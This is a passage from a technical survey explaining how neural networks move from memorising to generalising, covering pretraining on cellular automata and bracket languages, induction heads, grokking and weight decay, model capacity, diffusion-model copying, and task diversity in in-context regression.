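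For comparison, Lee and colleagues gave one model 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text in the added stage, about ten times as much as the automaton data, and let it keep its token layers. Surprisingly, the model that started on automata ended with 5% lower perplexity and got there 1.4 times as fast.

This doesn't mean that a token of automaton data is generally worth ten tokens of text, because both models went on to train on about 9 billion tokens of web text, so the extra text was just more of the same. The table suggests that a little extra text made almost no difference, whereas the automata helped the model learn something that it would learn slowly from text. Lee and colleagues think this is the habit of working out a hidden rule from the context. Each automaton sequence has a new rule, so memorising old ones is little use, whereas a model can predict a lot of text from common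 phrases and word associations.

The gains on reasoning tests were small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On HumanEval, a programming test, no gain over ordinary training was statistically significant. On BigBench-Lite, a mixture of reasoning tasks, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but fell from 15.4% to 15.0% with one. A model that improves only when it has several attempts has probably not become much more reliable.

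### Is intermediate complexity best?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" at the edge of chaos, where a system is hard to predict but still predictable. This agrees with the finding in section 2 that rule 54 had high epiplexity, while the repetitive rule 15 and the noisy rule 30 had little.

The results support only the first half of the claim that performance rises with complexity and then falls. Uniform and repeating automata were poor preparation, but chaotic rules did better on average than either, and the overall correlation with complexity is positive. The evidence for a fall at the chaotic end comes from certain Class III rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, whose networks did badly on the hard puzzles and chess. A correlation can't establish that performance rises and then falls, so the peak is an interpretation of the scatter of points.

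The three named rules are also closely related. Rule 150 sets a cell to 1 if its neighbourhood contains an odd number of 1s, and rule 105 does the opposite. Rule 146 differs from rule 150 in only one of eight entries. Networks often have trouble learning whether a count is odd or even, so these rules may be poor training data for that reason rather than because they are chaotic.

Lee and colleagues varied complexity more directly by sorting their sequences by gzip ratio, the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Models later trained on code did best with automata in the 30–40% band, and those later trained on web text did best with automata at 50% and above. The code collection compresses to about 32% of its size, and the web text to 60–70%. The researchers infer that automata help most when they are about as complex as the later data. Code is very repetitive and follows strict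 rules, so practice on regular patterns may suit it better.

Matching is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it comes from only two collections. The best band for code is in the middle, while the best for web text is the highest one tested. A gzip ratio also can't distinguish complicated structure from noise, so the band at 50% and above may contain both. The best level of complexity seems to depend on the later task, and no single level has been shown to be best for every task.

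A larger variety of possible rules didn't reliably help either. With ten or fifteen cell states, the benefit to language grew up to an intermediate amount of automaton data and then levelled off or shrank, while with two states it kept growing.

### Brackets and random networks

Like cellular automata, formal languages provide structure without meaning. They are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one language used by Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, brackets of many kinds must nest properly, as in ([{}]). In another, called shuffle Dyck, every bracket must still close but the pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. To predict such a string, a network has to track which brackets are still open, much as a reader of a long sentence has to remember the subject until the verb arrives.

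The crossing brackets worked best. A model with a billion weights that started on about 30 million bracket tokens needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that an ordinary model reached after 1.63 billion, a saving of 33%. It also did better on a test of grammar. (The bracket data in the table above were of the properly nested kind, so Lee and colleagues didn't compare their automata with the best formal language that Hu and colleagues had found.)

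Hu and colleagues predicted that a useful language needs two properties. It should contain dependencies inside other dependencies, as sentences do, and a transformer should be able to learn it in a way that still works on longer strings. Shuffle Dyck has both properties. Training on strings whose second half copies the first, which have neither property, didn't help the model predict text. But the ranking doesn't fit the prediction perfectly. Strings with only one kind of bracket have both properties, yet properly nested strings with 64 kinds, which lack the second, came closer to shuffle Dyck's results.

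Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, generated training data without choosing a language, by feeding random characters through neural networks with random weights. He used a new network for each batch and often fed the output back in for another round. This process adds regularities that a learner can find, though it can't add information in Shannon's sense. A transformer trained only on this data predicted Wikipedia text and computer code better than chance, and better than a simple model that counts which characters tend to follow which in the same passage.

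When Bloem trained the transformer further on Wikipedia or on the code of the Linux operating system, it reached its best performance about a million sequences sooner than a network trained from scratch. But it had already seen roughly 20 million artificial sequences, so this reduces the total amount of training only if the transformer is reused for many later tasks. The two networks ended at a similar level. In the automaton results, the advantage lasted to the end of training, but the models and datasets were very different in size. The transformer also failed on some easy artificial tasks, including one in which every string of six bits is followed by its reversal.

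Which rule helps most can depend on the later task. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained tiny transformers on brackets, copying, removing duplicates and other simple procedures. In one later task, the network received 30 pairs of symbols and had to give the partner of one symbol. Accuracy was 11.3% from a random start and 98.3% after training on nested brackets of four kinds. For reasons the researchers don't know, it was only 7.3% after training on crossing brackets of four kinds, although crossing brackets had been the better preparation for text.

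The network trained on nested brackets became very good at recall, but it scored 35.7% on adding numbers written backwards, compared with 76.4% for a network that started from random weights. Training on Rule 110 raised average accuracy on both kinds of addition, lowered accuracy on sorting and did not improve recall. Like Li's experiment in section 2, these results suggest that training on structured data helps when the later task needs the same kind of structure.

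### What the network keeps

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the input, and MLP layers then process each position separately. To find out which layers were responsible for the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset some of them to random values after training on automata and before training on text. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance most. For web text, keeping the MLPs from the automaton stage was worse than resetting them, and for code it made hardly any difference.

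A tiny transformer that had learned to copy its input scored 18.8% on the recall task when Shinnick and colleagues transferred all its weights, but 99.0% when they transferred only the attention layers. The other weights were apparently too specialised in copying. For backwards addition, however, training on rule 110 helped most when they transferred the whole network.

Attention layers can learn to look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. For example, if "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the prediction is "B". Attention units that do this are called induction heads. Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many units with this matching behaviour in models trained on automata as in models with random weights. The procedure counts as an abstraction in the sense of section 1 because it works for any pair of tokens.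 That would explain how training on patches of coloured cells could prepare a model for English.

Hu and colleagues tested directly whether a model keeps using what it learned from brackets after training on text. They identified the half of the attention units that mattered most for predicting brackets, trained the model on text, and then switched off the other half. The model predicted text much better with the remaining units than with a random half, but worse than with all of its units, so it also used units outside the bracket half.

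### Are the initial weights simply better?

Another possible explanation is that any training moves the weights into a range from which further training goes faster, since transformers are sensitive to the size of their initial weights. If so, the network would have learned no abstraction from the automata and brackets.

Hu and colleagues added a training stage in which models learned from random strings for as many steps as others spent on bracket strings. The models trained on random strings then predicted text worse than models without the added stage. Hu and colleagues also generated imitation bracket strings that matched the frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples in real ones but didn't follow the rule that every bracket must close. Models trained on any of these imitations predicted text worse than models trained on real bracket strings, though the gap narrowed as the imitations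 matched longer sequences.

Shinnick and colleagues tested the effect of weight size more directly by shuffling the weights within each layer. A shuffled layer contains the same numbers, so it keeps any benefit that comes from their size but loses whatever the network had encoded in their arrangement. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the best preparation for each task.

| Later task | Random start | Shuffled weights | Intact weights |
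|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11.3 | 17.2 | 98.9 |
| Addition | 59.1 | 61.0 | 87.8 |
| Sorting | 82.7 | 94.2 | 98.7 |
| Predicting a word in a story | 40.2 | 41.1 | 41.6 |

For recall and addition, almost all of the gain disappeared, so it must have depended on the arrangement. For sorting and language, more than half of the gain survived, so something other than the arrangement may account for much of the benefit on those tasks. However, the original language gain was only 1.4 percentage points, and the sorting scores varied widely between runs.

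At a larger scale, the evidence for language is more favourable. Lee and colleagues gave a new model random weights with the same simple statistics as those of a 400-million-weight model trained on automata. Its final perplexity on web text was 17.77, compared with 17.83 for an ordinary model and 16.32 for the one that kept its trained weights. A published method for setting attention weights without training reached 17.81. By this test, better initial statistics explain about 4% of the improvement from training on automata. Unlike shuffling, matching simple statistics doesn't preserve every individual value, so a shuffled version of the larger model would be a useful check.

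### The largest tests so far

The largest of these experiments, by Lee and colleagues, used a model with 3 billion weights and 98 billion tokens of text. Hu and colleagues stopped at a billion weights and 1.6 billion tokens. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the improvement on educational web text grew from 4% at 1.6 billion weights to 6% at 3 billion, with no sign of fading. But the most capable language models train on trillions of tokens, and a model trained on that much text may learn from it whatever it would have learned from the automata.

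More meaningless data doesn't overcome this limit, at least with present methods. Hu and colleagues found that training their smaller models on bracket strings helped only up to a point, after which further training on them made the models worse at learning text. For crossing brackets, the shortest duration they tried, 500 training steps, worked best.

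## How many examples it takes before a rule beats a list

A list of answers takes fewer bits than a rule when there are few examples and more when there are many, as the sheet of sums in section 1 showed. For a single task with a fixed rule, we can calculate the number of examples at which the two take the same number of bits and compare it with what trained networks do.

### Addition modulo 97

Addition modulo 97 works like a clock with hours numbered 0 to 96. After 96 the count returns to 0, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs of numbers to add and 97 possible answers. Storing one answer takes log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits, so storing the full table takes about 62,100 bits.

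Suppose that the rule takes 10,000 bits to write down, a figure chosen only for illustration. The cost of *n* examples is then

list: 6.6 × *n* bits

rule: 10,000 bits

The rule and the list are equally long at about 1,515 examples, or 16% of the table, and beyond that the rule is shorter. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed length of the rule. A 500-bit program, like the one for column addition in section 1, would be shorter than the list after only 76 examples.

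The analogy with a trained network fails in three ways. First, networks have far more space than they need. Morris and colleagues found that a transformer with two layers of width 128 can hold about 2.6 million bits, roughly 40 times the full table. If a network replaces a list with a rule, a shortage of space can't be the reason. Second, training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, not to shorten a description, and a network that has memorised its examples has few errors left to reduce. Third, the calculation treats the rule as already known, whereas a network has to reach it through many small changes to its weights.

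### Grokking

Networks sometimes switch from memorising examples to using a rule, and very late in training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on part of a table, such as addition or division modulo 97, and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbols themselves showed that 12 comes after 11. The network had to infer the missing entries from how the symbols combined in the entries it was given, much as a person fills in a Sudoku.

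In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got almost all of that half right in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps, so anyone who stopped the run at 50,000 would have concluded that it could only memorise. It needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of the second half right.

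The delay between fitting the training examples and generalising depended on the fraction of the table used for training. For a table that combines reorderings of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50% when the training fraction was around 25–30%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training examples hardly changed. With much larger fractions, accuracy on the training and held-out examples rose more or less together, so grokking in these experiments was typical of datasets that were only just large enough to generalise from.

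Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the other changes to training that Power and colleagues tried. It pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if it helps enough with the training examples. The famous million-step run used no weight decay, because the researchers wanted to show how late generalisation can begin.

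The network failed to generalise on some tables. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, it learned the training examples but didn't generalise within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table. The formula is short, but its answers were effectively random to this network, like the output of rule 30 in section 2.

### A critical dataset size

To explain the switch, it helps to know what the network switches to. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe the method that Nanda and colleagues had found inside networks trained on modular addition. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds angles. To add *a* and *b* modulo *p*, it gives each candidate answer *c* the score

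score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2πk(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

where k runs over a few whole numbers. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. An answer that is off by one still scores 0.998 if *p* is 97 and k is 1, but only −0.36 if k is 30, so a few values of k together single out the right answer.

Varma and colleagues propose that a network can contain two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, and that weight decay decides between them. Training minimises

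prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α is the strength of weight decay. Even after every training answer is right, the prediction loss can fall further if the network gives those answers higher scores. Higher scores usually require larger weights, which the other term penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights.

On this account, grokking happens when the generalising circuit is slower to learn than the memorising circuit but more efficient, meaning that it can produce the same scores with smaller weights. The memorising circuit forms first and gets the training answers right. The generalising circuit then grows because it is more efficient, and the memorising circuit shrinks. Varma and colleagues built a small simulation of two such circuits and reproduced the delay between fitting the training data and generalising.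 The delay disappeared when they made the circuits equally fast to learn, and the generalising circuit never took over when they made it the less efficient of the two.

The memorising circuit needs larger weights as it stores more examples, while the generalising circuit already covers new ones, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. This is the same calculation as in the modulo-97 example, with the size of the weights in place of bits. To test it, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that used the circle method did not.

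The account also predicted that a network that has generalised would go back to memorising if it continued training on too few examples, even though it already answered all of them correctly. Nobody had reported this effect before, and Varma and colleagues called it ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113 and then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the full task fell from 100% to nearly zero. As predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the subset size at which this happened.

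Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended at partial accuracy, and many others paused there. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million passes through the data, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%.

But these experiments don't give a single critical number. Networks that had once generalised ended at about 70% accuracy with 800–1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed around 2,000 to reach the same level. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept, since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns. They also acknowledge that their account is incomplete, because grokking can happen without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting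 weights, also tends to lead to efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does.

### What later experiments changed

Grokking isn't limited to arithmetic tables or neural networks, so its delayed generalisation isn't a sign of a special kind of insight. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in simpler statistical models, including linear regression.

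Experiments in 2026 have mostly confirmed that weight decay matters and have measured its effect more precisely. In one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that the delay before generalisation was almost exactly inversely proportional to weight decay, so doubling the decay halved the delay. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) finds the same relationship, and finds that the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) has the same effect as weight decay, although it tested only one architecture from one set of starting weights. Networks trained without weight decay in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) still generalised, slowly and after a long period of overfitting, even though the relationship, taken literally, implies that they never would. This supports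 the suspicion that something besides weight decay also promotes generalisation.

Some evidence also suggests that the size of the weights matters. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five kinds of network generalised at about the same average weight size, although they got there 6.9 times as fast with one type of unit as with another. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that accuracy on training and test cases rose together, with no delay, on a task called sparse parity. It argues that a delay occurs only when memorising takes much larger weights than generalising.

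The same paper uses this gap in weight size to explain why multiplication modulo 97 took about 3.5 times as long to generalise as addition. The result is strange because, as Power and colleagues point out, multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* also found the opposite, with multiplication faster than addition, when weight decay was at its best setting for each. These times evidently depend on training details that have little to do with the rule being learned.

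### When more examples slow learning down

Power and colleagues' results suggest that extra examples always speed up generalisation. So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found a task where they do so only up to a point. Their transformers compared two strings of five letters, each A, C, G or T, and had to fill in a 6 × 6 table of scores. Biologists use such tables to align DNA sequences. Each entry inside the table depends on three earlier ones:

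M(i, j) = max[M(i−1, j−1) + *s*, M(i−1, j) − 5, M(i, j−1) − 5]

where *s* is 5 if the two letters match and −4 if they don't. There are about a million possible pairs of strings, and So and colleagues trained on between 200 and 100,000 of them. The networks reached 98% accuracy on new pairs in the fewest steps at an intermediate size, a "sweet spot". With three-digit multiplication, by contrast, more data sped up learning until the benefit levelled off.

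Part of the explanation may be how long memorising takes. In an experiment by So and colleagues, each table came with four random bits, which the networks could only memorise. With few examples, the networks learned the tables and the random bits at about the same rate and did badly on new pairs. With more examples, they learned the tables first, even though four bits are much shorter than a table. The random bits took longer to learn as the dataset grew.

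So and colleagues also suggest that small datasets contain chance correlations that help a network learn. They tested this on rule 90, a cellular automaton that sets a cell to 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. In random rows, one neighbour alone doesn't predict the result, but in a small sample it will happen to do so slightly better than chance, which may give the network a start. These correlations weaken as the sample grows. When the researchers trained networks on rows with 13 to 15 ones out of 20, which makes single neighbours informative, the networks learned the rule in fewer steps on larger datasets, as measured on ordinary random rows.

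This doesn't establish the same cause for the alignment tables, where nobody has measured such coincidences. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) also found in *Less Data, Faster Training* that repeating a smaller dataset can save computation on several algorithmic tasks, and they too attribute the savings to biases in small samples. But So and colleagues note that some of the savings remained after Liu's group had removed the simplest coincidences, so those coincidences can't explain all of the savings.

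Larger datasets took more steps to reach the target. Each step used 160 examples regardless of dataset size, so larger datasets also needed more computation, though fewer passes through the data. This doesn't mean that larger datasets lead to lower final accuracy. The averages exclude runs that never reached the target within 50,000 steps.

### When the data exceed a model's capacity

The networks in the grokking experiments had plenty of spare capacity. Storing half of the division table takes about 31,000 bits, around 1% of what a network of that size can hold. But a language model trained on enough text can't store it all.

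To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. After up to a million training steps, they counted the bits that the model saved in encoding the strings. This number rose as they added strings and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity. The model with a capacity of 2.6 million bits, for example, could store the equivalent of about 3,700 strings.

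The 3.6 bits per weight from section 1 is strictly a lower limit, since better training might have stored more. Using 32 bits of precision for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision wasn't used to store data.

With real text, a model can also save space by learning patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of web text and trained models on samples of different sizes. Performance on new text got worse as the sample approached a model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the sample exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. One theory is that a model without room for each passage has to share information between passages, which leads it to generalise.

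Models trained on the largest samples could still complete some training passages word for word, but they completed unseen passages at nearly the same rate. Successful completions were therefore no longer evidence of memorisation.

Morris and colleagues call the change at full capacity "grokking", although it isn't a late jump within one training run. Running out of space may push a language model towards general patterns, but the arithmetic networks generalised without running out of space. Section 1 also described evidence that some models learn general patterns before they start to memorise.

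### Two clocks in diffusion models

Image generators can also learn in that order. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it bit by bit. It learns to do this by predicting the noise added to training images. The function with the smallest possible error on a finite training set always turns noise into one of the training images, so a perfectly fitted model could only make copies.

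Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. For a network with 4 million weights and a training set of *n* faces, they found two separate times:

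good new faces: after about 100,000 steps, whatever the value of *n*

copies: after about 300 × *n* steps

A model trained on 1,000 faces makes good faces without copying from 100,000 to 300,000 training steps. With 10,000 faces, it doesn't start copying until about 3 million steps. If the onset of copying stays proportional to the number of faces, a model trained on fewer than about 330 would start copying before its images are good.

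Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later with larger datasets, in proportion to their size, even when they used the whole training set at every step so that every model had seen each of its images equally often. This ruled out the explanation that copying is delayed because a model sees each image less often when there are more of them. They think the delay occurs because copying requires a very irregular function, with sharp changes around individual training images, whereas networks learn smooth functions first. The same two times appeared in a simplified model that they could solve mathematically.

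Wider networks reached both stages sooner by about the same factor, so the number of faces at which the window opens hardly changed. A network of a given size should also be unable to copy once the dataset is large enough, however long it trains, as with the capacity limit in language models. The experiments covered only networks with 1 to 16 million weights, and most used a simpler training method than is usual for diffusion models.

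### The same examples, different outcomes

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes 7,560 training runs that all used the same 368 of the 529 pairs for addition modulo 23. Only the learning rate and weight decay differed, yet the runs had different outcomes. The table gives one example of each.

| Outcome | What happened | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Ended above 90% on training pairs but not on the rest | 0.87 | 0.000033 |
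| Grokking | Ended above 90% on both | 2.36 | 0.00012 |
| Forgetting | Passed 90% on training pairs, then fell back | 1.43 | 0.0012 |
| Not fitting | Did not reach 90% on training pairs | 28.7 | 0.00019 |

Some of the memorising runs might have generalised with more time. Even so, nobody could have predicted a run's outcome from the number of examples alone.

The number of examples can also be a poor guide to how long the delay lasts. When half of each table is used for training, a larger modulus means both more examples and a different task. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* separates the two by training one network on two to four copies of the table for addition modulo 31, each with its own symbols. The delay was only 18–34% longer than the paper's theory predicts for modulus 31, whereas a prediction based on the number of examples was wrong by a factor of two to four.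 How much evidence a thousand examples provide about a rule depends on whether they come from one table or several.

Storing a longer list of examples takes more bits, larger weights and more training steps, so larger datasets tend to favour a rule if the learner can find one. This doesn't explain when the learner will find the rule or whether it will keep it. A network learning arithmetic may need to keep training long after it has fitted its examples, while a diffusion model trained on a small dataset has to stop before it begins to copy them.

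## How many different tasks it takes

The arithmetic networks in section 4 each had one rule to learn, and a network that has learned addition modulo 97 still can't solve a different kind of problem. To handle unfamiliar tasks, a learner needs a method for working out a new rule from a few examples. Whether it learns such a method depends on task diversity, which is the number of distinct tasks in the training data and how widely they are spread over the possible tasks.

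### In-context regression

Suppose each of a pupil's worksheets shows what several amounts of one unnamed foreign currency are worth, and she has to convert another amount. If her practice sheets used only two currencies, she can work out which one a new sheet uses and apply the rate she remembers. If every practice sheet used a different currency, she has to estimate the rate from the examples on the new sheet.

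In-context regression is the same problem with several inputs. Each sequence has a hidden set of weights, or coefficients, **w**, and every answer in the sequence follows

y = **w** · **x** + noise

where **w** · **x** means multiplying each input by its coefficient and adding the results. The network sees some pairs of **x** and y and predicts the answer for the next **x**. Its own weights stay fixed while it does this, so it can only learn the coefficients in context.

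Each set of coefficients is one task. Before training, the experimenter draws M tasks at random, and every training sequence uses one of them. The test sequences use newly drawn tasks.

### Stored tasks or a general method

A network can solve the training sequences by storing the M tasks and recognising which one is present. The best way to do this is to average the stored coefficients, weighting each task by how well it fits the examples so far:

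weight of task i ∝ exp(−(squared errors of task i, added up) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. No other method has a lower average error on the training tasks.

The alternative is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the examples alone and pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few of them. With one coefficient, the estimate is

ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

This is the best method for new tasks, provided that their coefficients come from a standard normal distribution.

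Suppose the stored slopes are 1 and 3, the new slope is 2.5 and σ² is 0.25. For simplicity, suppose also that every x is 1 and the noise happens to be zero, so every y is 2.5. After one example, the squared error is 2.25 for slope 1 and 0.25 for slope 3. Dividing the difference of 2 by 2σ² gives 4, so slope 3 gets e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of slope 1.

| Examples seen | Estimate from stored slopes | Ridge estimate |
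|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.96 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.46 |

Ridge regression gets closer to 2.5 with every example, while the first method settles on 3. But if the true slope were 3, the first method would reach it (to two decimal places) after one example, when ridge regression's estimate would still be 2.40. Training only on slopes 1 and 3 therefore favours storing those two values.

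### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression tasks with eight coefficients and up to 16 examples per sequence. They trained their main network, which had eight layers of width 128, on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, it behaved like the stored-task method, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

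The network switched somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (about 16,000 and 33,000). The researchers found this range by keeping the number of tasks fixed and training on more sequences from each. Below the range, the extra data moved the network away from ridge regression, so it did worse on new tasks, while above the range the extra data moved it closer.

This is surprising because the network still had plenty of opportunity to learn the individual tasks. With 33,000 tasks, each appeared in about 3,900 training sequences, and storing them would have given a lower training error. The tasks were also still too few for storing them to work as well as the general method, since the ideal stored-task method did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues also considered whether the network had stored the tasks imprecisely, which would blur them together and help with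 tasks in between. But the network outperformed even a blurred version of the stored-task method, for which they chose the amount of blur that did best on new tasks.

A smaller network, with four layers of width 64, had a lower threshold of between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Training it for up to 2 million steps, four times as long as before, didn't change the threshold. Below the threshold, the network first got closer to ridge regression and then moved away from it. The time before it began to move away grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks about doubled the time. Above the threshold, the network kept getting closer to ridge regression until training stopped.

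The threshold also depended on the learner. Weight decay lowered it but worsened performance, and making the small network wider or deeper raised it. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) covers a related problem in which the answer depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. It compares a learner that finds its own features with one that can only combine fixed features. Increasing the number of tasks from 24 to 192, with the total amount of data unchanged, narrowed the gap between training tasks and new tasks for both. The learner with fixed features lost accuracy on the training tasks, whereas the other learner mostly just got better at new ones.

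### Tasks per coefficient

Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks when each task had 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, or about 2,000 tasks per coefficient. If the network had needed a stored task close to every possible new one, the threshold would have grown exponentially with the number of coefficients.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derive a transition of this kind mathematically. They study a stripped-down transformer with a single attention layer, no MLP and no normalisation of the attention scores. Apart from a term that involves the average of y², it predicts

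ŷ = **x**_new · Γ · (average of y**x** over the examples)

where Γ is a matrix that the network learns in training. With one coefficient and no noise, yx equals wx², so the average of yx is w times the average of x². Γ then only has to divide by the average of x² to recover w. The whole method for solving new tasks is therefore contained in one matrix, whose size grows with the square of the number of coefficients, d.

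Lu and colleagues let d grow while the number of tasks and the length of each sequence grew in proportion to d, and the number of training sequences in proportion to d². In this limit they could calculate the error exactly, and they found a transition from memorising the training tasks to solving new ones as M/d increased. Experiments with full transformers followed the same scaling. One reason the number of tasks needed scales with d is that coefficients can vary in d independent directions, so fewer than d training tasks must leave some out. The theory doesn't explain the figure of 2,000, which comes from particular transformers trained in a particular way.

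Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) point out in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* that the simplified network also can't represent the stored-task method exactly, so the theory can't show a network learning the general method first and dropping it later.

### Loss against complexity

Why would a network use ridge regression when storing the tasks gives a lower training error? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it with a trade-off similar to the two-part cost in section 1. A list of tasks takes more bits to write down as it gets longer, but ridge regression takes the same number of bits however many tasks there are. After N training steps, their formula for the odds that the network uses the stored-task method is

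log odds = γ N^(1−α) (L_gen − L_mem) − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

L_mem and L_gen are the average losses of the stored-task and general methods on the training tasks. K_mem and K_gen are their complexities, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each method needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks. The predicted output mixes the two methods' outputs in proportions set by the odds.

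Early in training, the second term dominates and favours the simpler general method. The first term grows with training and eventually favours the stored tasks. The two terms are equal at

N* = [ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / γ(L_gen − L_mem)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, the exponent would be 2, and doubling the complexity term would delay the switch to memorising by a factor of four. Adding tasks makes the list more complex and also brings the two losses closer together, so the delay grows faster than the number of tasks.

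With three constants fitted to part of the data from 11 training runs, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions on average. It also worked for a classification task and for one in which the network sees balls drawn from one of M urns and predicts the next ball. Wider networks had a smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty for complexity, and kept memorising at higher numbers of tasks. But the compressed size of a program is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a transformer to learn, which Wurgaft and colleagues call a crucial limitation.

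Their account also conflicts with part of what Raventós and colleagues reported. In the urn experiments, even networks trained on many urns drifted slowly towards the stored-task method, whereas the regression networks above the threshold had moved only towards the general one. This doesn't refute the regression result, since the tasks are different, but the regression networks might also have started to memorise if training had lasted long enough.

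Cagnetta and Christensen reach a similar conclusion for the urn problem without fitting any constants. In their version, each urn is a topic with its own word frequencies, and a document is a series of words drawn from one topic. The general method predicts a word from how often it has already appeared in the document:

(number of appearances + 1) / (words so far + vocabulary size)

With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, a network that stores the topics has to learn 512 × 31 = 15,872 separate frequencies. The general method belongs to a family of rules with only 32² = 1,024 adjustable numbers, and this stays the same if there are more topics. A network can therefore learn the general method from less data. Once the training words far outnumber the stored frequencies, the remaining loss from not knowing the topics perfectly is about

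(topics × (vocabulary size − 1)) / (2 × training words)

so twice as many topics require twice as many words. Small transformers followed this relationship. In one run, the loss on unseen topics fell at first and then rose as the network specialised in the training topics. By this theory, any network that is flexible enough will specialise eventually if the set of tasks is fixed, and a larger set only postpones it.

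### Two circuits and two thresholds

If a network is too small to store all the tasks, it could keep generalising for as long as it trains. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for such a storage limit in two-layer transformers trained to predict each next state in sequences from M fixed Markov chains. Each chain has ten states, and the current state determines the probabilities of the next one.

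The researchers traced the general method and the stored-task method to different circuits. The general method uses an induction head, the matching mechanism described in section 3, which here averages over whatever followed the current state earlier in the sequence. To recognise a stored chain, the network encodes each pair of neighbouring states and averages these codes over the sequence. This average indicates which chain is present, and the last MLP combines it with the current state to look up the right odds. When the researchers inserted the average from one chain's sequence while the network was processing a sequence from another chain, the network predicted as though the sequence came from the first chain.

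All the networks began by using only the overall frequency of each state. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then memorised the chains. With more, they formed an induction head first. Gibson and colleagues explain this first threshold as a race between memorising, which takes longer when there are more chains, and forming an induction head, which takes about the same time regardless. To test this, they slowed down the learning of the induction head, which roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation instead, by telling part of the network which chain it was seeing, raised the threshold tenfold. At 94 chains, some of the 64 networks they trained formed an induction head quickly, while others, which differed only in their starting weights, never formed one during the run.

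Generalisation above the first threshold was often temporary. The networks did well on new chains for a while, then memorised the training chains and got worse on new ones. Similarly, the face generators in section 4 made good new images before they started to copy. With M training chains, the length of the good period grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − M)², so halving the distance to 7,000 made it about four times as long.

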